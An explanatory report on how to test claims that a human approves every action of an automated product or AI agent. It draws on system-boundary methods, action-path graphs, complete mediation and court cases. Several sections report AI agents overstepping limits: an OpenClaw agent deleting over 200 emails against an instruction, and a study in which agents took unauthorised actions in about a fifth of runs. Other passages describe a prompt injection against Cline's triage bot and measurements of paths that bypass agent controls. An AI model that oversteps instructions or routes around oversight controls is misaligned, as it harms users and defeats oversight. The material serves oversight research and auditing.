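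3. They look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Releasing a payment is unsafe if the account number has changed since the last one and nobody has checked it.
4. They work out why somebody might take that action anyway. In this case, the screen does not show that the number has changed.

An engineer who tested only the approval screen would find no fault in it, and the sync job may also be working as its designers intended. Thomas (2024) stresses in the teaching slides *STPA Introduction* that an unplanned interaction among components can cause an accident even when the software works as designed. The analysis puts the sync job inside the boundary because it contributes to the loss, whichever team or module it belongs to.

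Leveson and Thomas also advise analysts to draw the system boundary around the parts over which the system's designers have some control. At a nuclear plant, the wind may carry a radioactive release towards a city, but engineers can control only the release. Similarly, the invented vendor can't prevent thieves from forging invoices, but it can decide whether its software overwrites bank details without asking. The method depends on an honest list of losses, because a vendor that listed only "a payment leaves without a click" would finish all four steps and find nothing wrong.

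Business buyers are more likely to see a boundary drawn in a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's managers choose the service and describe the system behind it, including infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. They identify the subcontractors whose controls the service depends on and decide how to treat each one. They also assert in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate. The accountant examines the description and the design of the controls and, in a "Type 2" report, tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

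The managers can treat a subcontractor in two ways. Under the inclusive method, they include its relevant controls in the description and the auditor tests them, which requires the subcontractor's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the description covers what the subcontractor does and which controls the company expects it to have, but the auditor does not examine those controls. A company that runs its software on a large cloud provider's computers normally carves the provider out.

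A carve-out is fair because the reader can see it. Suppose the invented vendor hires another firm to send the refunds. A SOC 2 reader would learn from the description that the firm exists and that the auditor did not examine its controls, and could ask the firm for its own report. But companies usually give SOC 2 reports only to customers and serious prospects, so someone who reads "a human approves every action" on the web page has no such description to consult. The carve-out method is also meant for other companies' controls, so it doesn't justify leaving out a scheduler that the vendor's own engineers wrote.

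### When the automated step comes before the human one

A company may also argue that its automation only prepares a decision that somebody else makes. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued this before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU for a ruling.

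Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because any harm to the applicant came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. But the CJEU ruled, according to the law firm Michalsons, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

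Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, identifies two arguments in the judgment. The first was the Wiesbaden court's factual report that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The second was that applicants would lose access to information if SCHUFA were right. People subject to automated decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not demand that information from the agency, and the bank would generally not have it. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

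The invented assistant is in a similar position to SCHUFA when it reads an invoice, picks the supplier and fills in the amount. If the bookkeeper releases almost every payment as the software prepared it, the vendor will struggle to argue that these steps are mere preparation and lie outside a claim about human approval. However, the CJEU was interpreting one word in a law that protects individuals' data, and its ruling does not govern advertising or payments between companies. A high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since a bookkeeper who checks every invoice carefully will still accept nearly all of them if the software is nearly always right. But the ruling shows that a company can't always put its automation outside the boundary by pointing to a person at another company who acts last.

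### A hard case: Cline's unattended bot

Cline presents its coding agent as one that asks for permission before acting. In its public code repository, Cline promises a "human-in-the-loop GUI to approve every file change and terminal command" (the GUI, or graphical interface, is a panel in the programmer's editor). A one-line summary beside this description adds "with your permission every step of the way". An older copy of the description, which credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, contains the same words about approval. In another version, Cline tells users that every edit and command requires their approval, and immediately after that they can let the agent run on its own.

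The company also used AI agents in its own work. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it added a bot on 21 December 2025 to sort the problem reports filed in the repository. The bot was built on Anthropic's Claude Code, not on Cline. It started whenever anybody filed a report, and it could run commands without a person's approval. A stranger could write a report that tricked the bot into running harmful commands, and from there obtain the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

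Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to the company on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the bot within half an hour. Staff began replacing the credentials but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one working. On 17 February, somebody used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the bot as the reported way in and the intruder as unknown.

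The damage was small. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours, and OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low and notes that the incident did not affect Cline's editor extensions. One of those extensions has 11 million users, by Cline's count.

There is a good case that the bot was part of the product for the purposes of the approval claim. Cline chose it, configured it and could switch it off. The result was also very close to what the claim leads users to rule out, because a command ran on their computers and installed software they had not agreed to. Cline's documentation lists installing a package as an example of a command that commonly requires approval. Users can't get the product without the process that delivers it, so a weakness in that process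 affects them however carefully they read the approval panel.

There are equally concrete reasons not to count the bot as part of the product. No customer ever received it, and the product did not change when Cline removed it. The sentence about approving every change describes the editor extension, whose approval panel kept working throughout, while the altered release was of the command-line tool. An intruder who had stolen the same credentials from an employee's laptop could have published the same release, and nobody would have blamed a missing approval. On this view, Cline had a serious security failure in its publishing process, but that is a separate issue from whether its agent asks before it acts.

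The second view fits Cline's words better. A programmer who reads about approving "every file change and terminal command" will think of what the agent does during a task, not how the company sorts incoming reports. If Cline had made the wider promise that nothing would run on users' computers without their permission, the publishing process would be inside the boundary, and the February release would have broken that promise for everyone who installed it. The bot would then matter as a route into that process, but nobody would need to approve each label it put on a report.

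### A test for what belongs inside

Anyone who argues for a wide boundary has to explain where it ends. The bot led to the release, the release passed through a public software registry, the registry runs on somebody's servers, and automatic equipment keeps the servers supplied with power. If every link counted, no product could meet an oversight claim, and vendors might sensibly stop making such claims. A causal connection is therefore not enough. That doesn't entitle the vendor to choose any boundary it likes, because a narrow enough boundary would let every product pass. Three questions can help determine where the boundary goes, and the answers depend on the claim as well as on the software.

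**Who controls the automation?** Control includes choosing the automation, configuring it and being able to stop it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parties to an agent's action into five layers: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools they call. The layers follow authority rather than where the software runs, which is the right approach here too. A sync job that runs on the customer's server may still be the vendor's if the vendor wrote it and set its schedule. The paper considers only requests that come through an AI model, so anyone who borrows its layers has to add conventional automation such as the scheduler.

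Control over a product's automation is often shared. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) find in the Singapore Consensus that responsibility for agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them alone can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure. This should not allow each of them to disclaim responsibility for the whole system. A vendor should count as controlling any automation that it could change or switch off, even if a customer could do so too.

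**Can it cause the harm that readers think the claim rules out?** If a vendor claims "a human approves every action" on a page about bill payments, the harm is a payment, message or record change that nobody agreed to. Automation can cause this directly, as the refund rule does, or by changing what the person sees and approves, as the sync job does. A program that compresses old log files can do neither, so the vendor can leave it out of what counts as the product.

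**Would the reader expect the claim to cover it?** Readers have no expectations about software they have never heard of, so they should first be given a plain one-sentence description of what it does. If finance managers were told that "each night the software replaces suppliers' bank details without asking anyone", most would probably object that the vendor had promised otherwise. Most would not think the promise covered an AI bot that sorts bug reports on the vendor's website.

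Automation counts as part of the product if the vendor controls it, it can cause the harm, and the reader would expect the claim to cover it. The table applies these three criteria to the invented vendor's claim.

| Automation | Who controls it | Can it cause the harm? | Would readers expect the claim to cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sync job | Vendor and customer | Yes, by redirecting payments | Yes | Inside |
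| Refund rule | Vendor and customer | Yes, up to the refund limit | Yes | Inside |
| Customer's own script that sends payments through the assistant | Customer | Yes | Probably | Outside, but the vendor should say so |
| Vendor's update program | Vendor | Yes, by changing the approval gate | Doubtful | Outside, but the vendor should keep watching it |
| Bank's fraud filter | Bank | No, it only blocks or delays payments | No | Outside |
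| Vendor's payroll software | Vendor | No | No | Outside |

The two mixed results need different treatment. The vendor doesn't control a customer's script, so it can't make its claim true of the script and has to limit the claim instead. The update program is more like one of NIST's enabling systems. Few readers would expect a person at their own company to approve each update, but the vendor's engineers should treat every update as a possible change to the approval gate and check afterwards that the gate still works.

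The question about readers' expectations is the easiest to abuse. A vendor that answers it alone will tend to conclude that readers didn't expect inconvenient functions to count as part of the product, while a hostile critic will conclude that they expected every function to count. A survey of likely buyers can check this too, if it describes each function plainly. It also helps to write down the boundary, with a reason for each exclusion, before anyone counts how many effects passed an approval gate. Otherwise, a vendor that gets 36% for the product as sold will be tempted to narrow the boundary to the payments module and say that it had always meant only that module.

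## Tracing every route by which the system acts

Once a vendor has decided which automation is part of its product, it can test the word "every" by finding all the ways that automation acts. An action path is a route from a trigger or a model's decision to an effect. The invented assistant has five action paths, which start from an arriving invoice, the scheduler's clock, the nightly sync, a rejected payment and a customer's overpayment. Only the path from invoice to payment passes through an approval gate.

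### The condition behind "every action"

These routes form a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Let G be the graph. Some of its points are triggers (T), some are effects (F) and some are approval gates (A). The claim that a human approves every action holds only if this condition does:

In G − A, the graph without its approval gates, no path along the arrows leads from any point in T to any point in F.

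Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cut. In the hypothetical product, removing the approval screen breaks the route from invoice to payment but leaves the other four routes intact, so the claim is false. A computer can check the condition almost instantly because it needs to visit each point and arrow only once.

The hard part is drawing the graph. Leaving out an arrow can only hide routes, so an incomplete graph makes the claim look better than it is. The direction of the search also matters. An engineer who traces forward from the approval screen finds one arrow to the bank, but tracing back from the bank reveals three, for approved payments, retries and refunds.

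Some approval gates don't belong in A. If the screen releases a payment after 24 hours without an answer, the payment can go through without the bookkeeper. A standing permission has a similar effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that the most common approval prompt in commercial agents lets users extend a single "allow" to the rest of the session or make it permanent. Each time a user does this, they add an arrow that bypasses the gate, so a graph that was once accurate may become wrong even if no engineer has changed the code.

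### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A system can also act through people. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's weapons-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a gun. The system analyses pictures from the school district's cameras and sends images of suspected weapons to trained staff, who confirm or cancel the alert.

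The schools and the police gave a timeline in a joint statement, which appears in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The student told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

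The reviewers had made the right decision within two minutes. But the system also notified other administrators "for awareness purposes", and the principal didn't immediately realise that the reviewers had cancelled the alert, as ABC17 News reported. Two routes led from the camera to the police, and human review covered only one of them. Omnilert said that its system is designed to identify possible threats and pass them to human review, which accurately described the reviewers' route but left out the other.

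Unlike the invented scheduler, the second route included people, and the principal and the school officer each made a decision. But neither was responsible for confirming the alert, and the reviewers' refusal did not bind them. Counting the people along a route is not enough, because an approval gate needs someone whose refusal stops the effect.

In response, the district added reminders about these notifications to its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials. Both measures leave the second route in place and depend on staff remembering a rule.

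### Complete mediation

Computer security has called the graph condition "complete mediation" since the 1970s. It is one of eight principles that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for designing systems that several people share. The principle reads "Every access to every object must be checked for authority". The objects they had in mind were mostly stored files and programs, but the principle applies equally well to payments and emails.

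Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation forces designers to consider the whole system, including how it starts, recovers from failure, shuts down and undergoes maintenance. Two of the invented product's unattended paths, the retry routine and the sync job, handle recovery and maintenance respectively. Engineers tend to think of such functions as housekeeping, which is one reason a list of "actions" can omit them.

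Two more of their observations apply to approval gates. They advised scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed since. A standing permission is a remembered result of this kind. They also preferred systems that refuse everything except what a rule allows. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system that allows everything except what a rule forbids may go unnoticed.

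The invented harness keeps a list of actions that need approval, and payments are on it. When the support team added refunds, nobody put them on the list, so refunds went out unreviewed. If the harness had instead held every action for approval except those on a list of exemptions, the first refund would have appeared on the bookkeeper's screen.

Later work stresses that complete mediation is a property of the installed system, not of the gate itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how software should approve an AI agent's high-risk actions. It defines the boundary as the last point at which the system can deny an action, and says that whether every route crosses that boundary depends on the deployment. A company that buys an excellent approval product therefore still has to trace its own routes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that mediation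 is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gate. It treats every process that runs for the agent as part of the agent, including those that the agent's own code starts.

Tracing every route by which a system acts is a demanding standard. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a NIST security control for a "reference monitor", a checking mechanism that must be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse. NIST leaves this control out of its standard sets, even the one for high-impact systems. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a reminder email that nobody approves is not necessarily a design fault.

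### A search in seven steps

A vendor or an outside checker can turn the condition into a search:

1. List everything outside the product that it can change. For the invented assistant, that means bank accounts, supplier records in the accounting software and other people's inboxes.
2. For each item, find every program with a password, key or connection that lets it make the change.
3. Work backwards from each program to whatever can start it, such as a person, the clock, an incoming message, an error, another program or a model's decision. Ask separately about start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.
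4. Mark the approval gates. Strike out any that let an action through when nobody answers, and draw each standing permission as an arrow around its gate.
5. Remove the gates and list every route that still leads to an effect. These are the unattended paths.
6. Compare the graph with records that the product doesn't write itself, such as bank statements and the mail server's log. An effect that matches no route means that an arrow is missing.
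7. Put a gate on each unattended path, close it, or name it in the claim. Repeat the search whenever the software, its settings or its permissions change.

The second step is easier when fewer programs can reach the bank. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended giving each program only the privileges it needs, partly because this leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. The invented vendor could remove the retry routine's own bank connection and have the routine resubmit payments through the approval screen. The search would then find two arrows into the bank instead of three.

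### What guardscope measured

The sixth step matters because a control's own log can't show actions the control didn't detect. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a tool that measures these missed actions. It compares the decisions a control reports with an independent record from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs and use the network.

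The tracing began with an inventory of 15 action paths that an agent's harness can take. These include tools that run inside the harness, file or network operations that the harness performs directly, programs that it starts, and programs that keep running after the task has finished. The inventory also covers direct network connections and connections through a helper program on the same machine. Three paths are calls to separate tool servers, one over the web and two over local connections. Other paths include tools that call other tools, sub-agents, and jobs left with a scheduler to run later.

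The remaining three routes are easy to overlook. A harness may act on a model's text even when the model has made no tool call. The harness may also use its connection to a tool server for something other than a tool call, or the server may send a request back to the harness.

Toyoda and colleagues then considered eight placements for a control, including no control. A control checks an action that crosses a point where the control can evaluate it. A separate barrier, such as a network filter, may prevent an action before it happens. An action bypasses the control if it crosses no such point and no barrier prevents it. The table counts the outcomes that the researchers derived for the 15 paths.

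| Where the control sits | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool calls over the web | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, with direct network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Same again, with local tool calls sent through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
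| Policy engine inside the agent's program | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths, including jobs left with a scheduler, bypass every control outside the kernel, so adding more controls of the same kinds leaves those paths uncovered. Gateways were nevertheless the largest group of existing products that the researchers classified.

A kernel-level control covers more routes than a gateway but provides less information about each action. A gateway receives the whole request, including the tool's name and the details of the action. A kernel-level control detects that some program opened a certain file or connection, but not which tool call caused it. A bookkeeper could not approve a payment on that information, so the kernel is a good place to look for missing routes but a poor place to ask for human approval.

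To test the derivations, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness under each of the eight arrangements. No model took part, so every run attempted the same actions. Before each run, they sent one action that the control had to refuse, and they started measuring only after the refusal had taken effect and appeared in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have appeared to miss every action. When a control reported a refusal, they confirmed from the kernel record that the action had left no trace.

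In the kernel-level run, the control checked 7 of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. All seven tool calls and one network message bypassed it. The derived figure of 13 paths is the number a kernel control could check if it watched every relevant kind of event, but ActPlane, the product tested, watches only some. In the run that combined the harness's permission system with a gateway, the controls checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. On these figures, the two arrangements together would have missed only the network message, although the researchers did not run them together.

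One result seems to contradict the derivation. Toyoda and colleagues list programs started by the harness as a path that its permission system checks, but in the runs, the actions that started programs bypassed that system every time. The two results probably concern different paths. The harness can start a program in response to a tool call, which its permission system inspects first, or code already running inside the harness can start one directly, with no new call to inspect. The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and those four did not include programs started by a tool call. The test therefore seems to have used direct starts, though Toyoda and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

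The results for the other 11 paths, and all entries that depend on set-up, come from analysis alone. The inventory may be incomplete, since the researchers settled it by discussion among themselves and with two AI models. An action counts as "checked" if a control could evaluate it, even if the control's decision was wrong.

In these tests, software applied the policy, and no one approved actions by hand. The figures are best read as an upper limit for an oversight claim, because a person can't use a control to approve actions that don't pass through it. The inventory also starts from the agent's harness, so it doesn't cover the hypothetical sync job, which runs without one. A vendor using the inventory has to add its conventional automation separately.

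### When a pause stops only one branch

An agent may carry out several actions at the same time, which complicates the graph. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held the action that needed approval, but another action from the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to stop it.

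Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for one framework. All 577 effects that ran in the same step as the gate occurred during the pause, while none of the 363 effects that came after the gate did. With real AI models in control, effects occurred during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. These tests used tasks designed to make the problem possible. The problem did not appear on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time.

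The graph has to show each parallel branch separately, with its own gate or none, because an engineer who draws the pause as stopping the whole run will wrongly conclude that nothing gets past it. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework, whose guarantees hold only under complete mediation, meaning that every effect must pass through the gate.

### A gate and an instruction

An approval gate works regardless of what the model outputs, because ordinary software holds the action. An instruction such as "ask before you delete anything" is text that the model might not follow. The instruction doesn't remove any arrow from the graph, so it doesn't belong in A.

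Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces a post of 23 February 2026 in which Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

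Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier parts of a conversation that has grown too long for the model to take in at once. Yue's instruction was apparently lost in the process. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" because she had tried the instruction only on a small set of emails.

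The explanation is plausible but uncertain. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later replied to Yue that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, since her question had just restated the rule. The cause makes little difference to an oversight claim, because the only safeguard on the delete function was a text instruction. If the email software had held each deletion until Yue pressed a button, her emails would have been safe whether the model lost the instruction or disregarded it.

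A larger study, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), measured how often agents overstep such instructions. It developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted confidential code on the forum from the user's account.

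The researchers ran every task with four AI models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

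Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so the 19.2% figure reflects how well agents keep to instructions when nothing else restrains them. It does not show that approval gates fail a fifth of the time, and it is not the rate for everyday work, because the tasks came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The AI judge may also have missed some violations, since it looked only for actions that the researchers had specified in advance.

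Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't show that asking reduced overstepping, because an agent may be more likely to ask when the limits of a task are clear. The model also chose whether to ask, and it asked in only about a third of runs. An agent that usually asks may make a product better, but the vendor can't claim that users approve every action.

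*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested written instructions and a software gate in the same experiment. Coding agents worked on small projects that contained temptations, such as a forbidden route to a blocked service. Some projects included a page of rules for the agent to read. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents attempted a forbidden action five times, three without the rules and two with them, and the gate blocked every request. With no gate, and with a neutral text in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs.

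The experiment provides better evidence about the gate than about the rules. The numbers are small, and an error in Dhuri's run script left the gate on in most of the runs meant to test the rules alone. All the agents also ran with their usual permission prompts off.

### Counting a month of effects

The graph shows which routes are possible, and coverage measures how much traffic each carries. Suppose a large customer's copy of the invented assistant produces 10,000 effects in one month.

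| Effect | Trigger | Number | Passes an approval gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Invoice arrives | 4,000 | Yes |
| Reminder emails | Clock | 2,500 | No |
| Edits to supplier records | Nightly sync | 2,000 | No |
| Retried payments | Bank rejects a payment | 900 | No |
| Refunds | Customer overpays | 600 | No, a standing permission applies |

The bookkeeper approved 4,000 effects, and coverage, the approved share, depends on what the vendor divides that number by:

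- For the approval screen, coverage is 4,000 ÷ 4,000, or 100%.
- For movements of money, it is 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 900 + 600), or 72.7%. This counts each instruction to the bank, whether or not the bank accepts it.
- For the whole system, it is 4,000 ÷ 10,000, or 40%.

The choice of boundary decides which figure a claim needs, and for the product that the invented vendor advertises it is 40%.

The vendor could also raise its figures by changing what counts as approved, without the bookkeeper looking at any more transactions. If it treats a retry as part of the original approval, coverage rises to 89.1% for money (4,900 of 5,500) and 49% for the system. If it also treats the refund rule as approval of each refund, coverage for money reaches 100%.

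Counting retries as approved is reasonable when the account and the amount stay the same. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a stricter design in which each approval covers one exact request and can be used only once, so a second attempt or a changed recipient needs a new approval. A vendor that counts retries as approved should at least report them separately, so that readers can calculate the total with and without them.

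Counting effects also gives a small refund the same weight as a large payment. If payments and retries average $2,000 and refunds average $40, the bookkeeper approved about 81% of the money but 72.7% of the transactions. Neither figure includes the 2,000 record edits, some of which may determine where the money goes.

A vendor that only wants a higher percentage may put gates in the wrong places. Sending all 2,500 reminders to the bookkeeper for approval would raise the system's coverage from 40% to 65%, but it would add to her work without protecting any payments. Sending her the 900 retries would raise coverage only to 49%, but she might stop a supplier from being paid twice.

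Even a month with 100% coverage wouldn't prove that the approval gates cut every route. A routine that runs only at the end of the tax year, or after a power failure, leaves no effects to count in an ordinary month. The graph, on the other hand, can contain an unattended path that nothing has ever used. A checker therefore needs both the graph and the count. The count should come from the bank, the mail server and the accounting software, because the assistant's own log may list only the actions that passed through its approval screen, in which case coverage calculated from it would always be 100%.

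## Testing whether the approvals are real

Coverage counts every effect that passed an approval gate, even if nobody judged it. When the hypothetical bookkeeper presses the button, the money goes out whether or not she compared the invoice with the order. A vendor that claims she "approves" payments therefore needs evidence of what she does before she presses it.

### What has to happen at the gate

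For an approval to be real, the person has to see the action, be able to judge it and be able to refuse it.

The approval screen leaves out the supplier's account number, so a bookkeeper approving a payment doesn't see when the sync job has changed that number.

Judging a payment takes time and knowledge. If 400 payments are waiting and the bank's deadline is an hour away, the approver has nine seconds for each. A temporary worker with the whole day free might do no better, because he has never seen the orders and can't tell which invoices the company owes.

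A refusal has to stop the action, and refusing has to be a normal part of the reviewer's job. A "reject" button is of little use if the software resubmits the payment the next morning, or if the bookkeeper's manager rates her by how fast she clears the queue.

A buyer takes "a human approves every action" as a reason to expect that fewer things will go wrong, and a click made without reading the request gives no such reason. A vendor could reply that a click is an approval whatever the person was thinking, just as a signature can bind somebody who never read the contract. The comparison has some force, since the customer may well have to bear the loss after a careless click. But the rule about signatures only settles who bears the loss once something has gone wrong.

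### How the law defines human involvement

Under several laws, the consequences of an automated decision depend on whether a person took part in it, so legislators and regulators have had to define what counts as taking part. Most of these laws would not cover the invented assistant, because it pays companies and decides little about individuals, but their definitions are still useful for checking a claim that a person "approves" what it does.

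The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

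Article 14 mostly concerns what a system lets people do. A provider can build a screen that lets somebody override the software, but the person using it may never do so. A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by amending the Act after delays to the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

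Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the provision behind the SCHUFA case, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. But guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not meet this requirement.

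The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a similar approach, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

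California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, are the most concrete. They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

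A vendor could apply California's test to its own approval screen almost word for word. The invented bookkeeper has the required authority and knows how to read the screen, but she can't analyse an account number it doesn't show. Neither California nor the other lawmakers set a minimum review time or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

### The Cigna case

A dispute over review times began in March 2023, when ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. In many US states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compared each billed test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justified it. When the two did not match, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off.

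According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many such cases they had cleared.

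Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On a page of facts, Cigna puts the number at about 50 tests and procedures. It reports that the software automatically approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors, the company's reviewing doctors, look at the mismatches. Cigna also denies there that the process involves algorithms or AI. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but nothing in the reporting suggests that an AI model made these decisions.

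Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that its policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director" but that the software made them. Cigna answered that a medical director did decide, because the patients themselves said doctors used the system to deny the claims.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courts sometimes defer to an insurer's interpretation of its own plan. Drozd found that, even with such deference, reading the promise to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

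As Courthouse News explains, a judge at this stage considers only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed much of the case. Three of the six patients dropped out because a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that their claims had none. The patients offered no evidence against this.

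In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors approved denials after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The case is still open. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two remaining named patients planned to ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of a wider class, and the court's schedule put the trial in November 2027.

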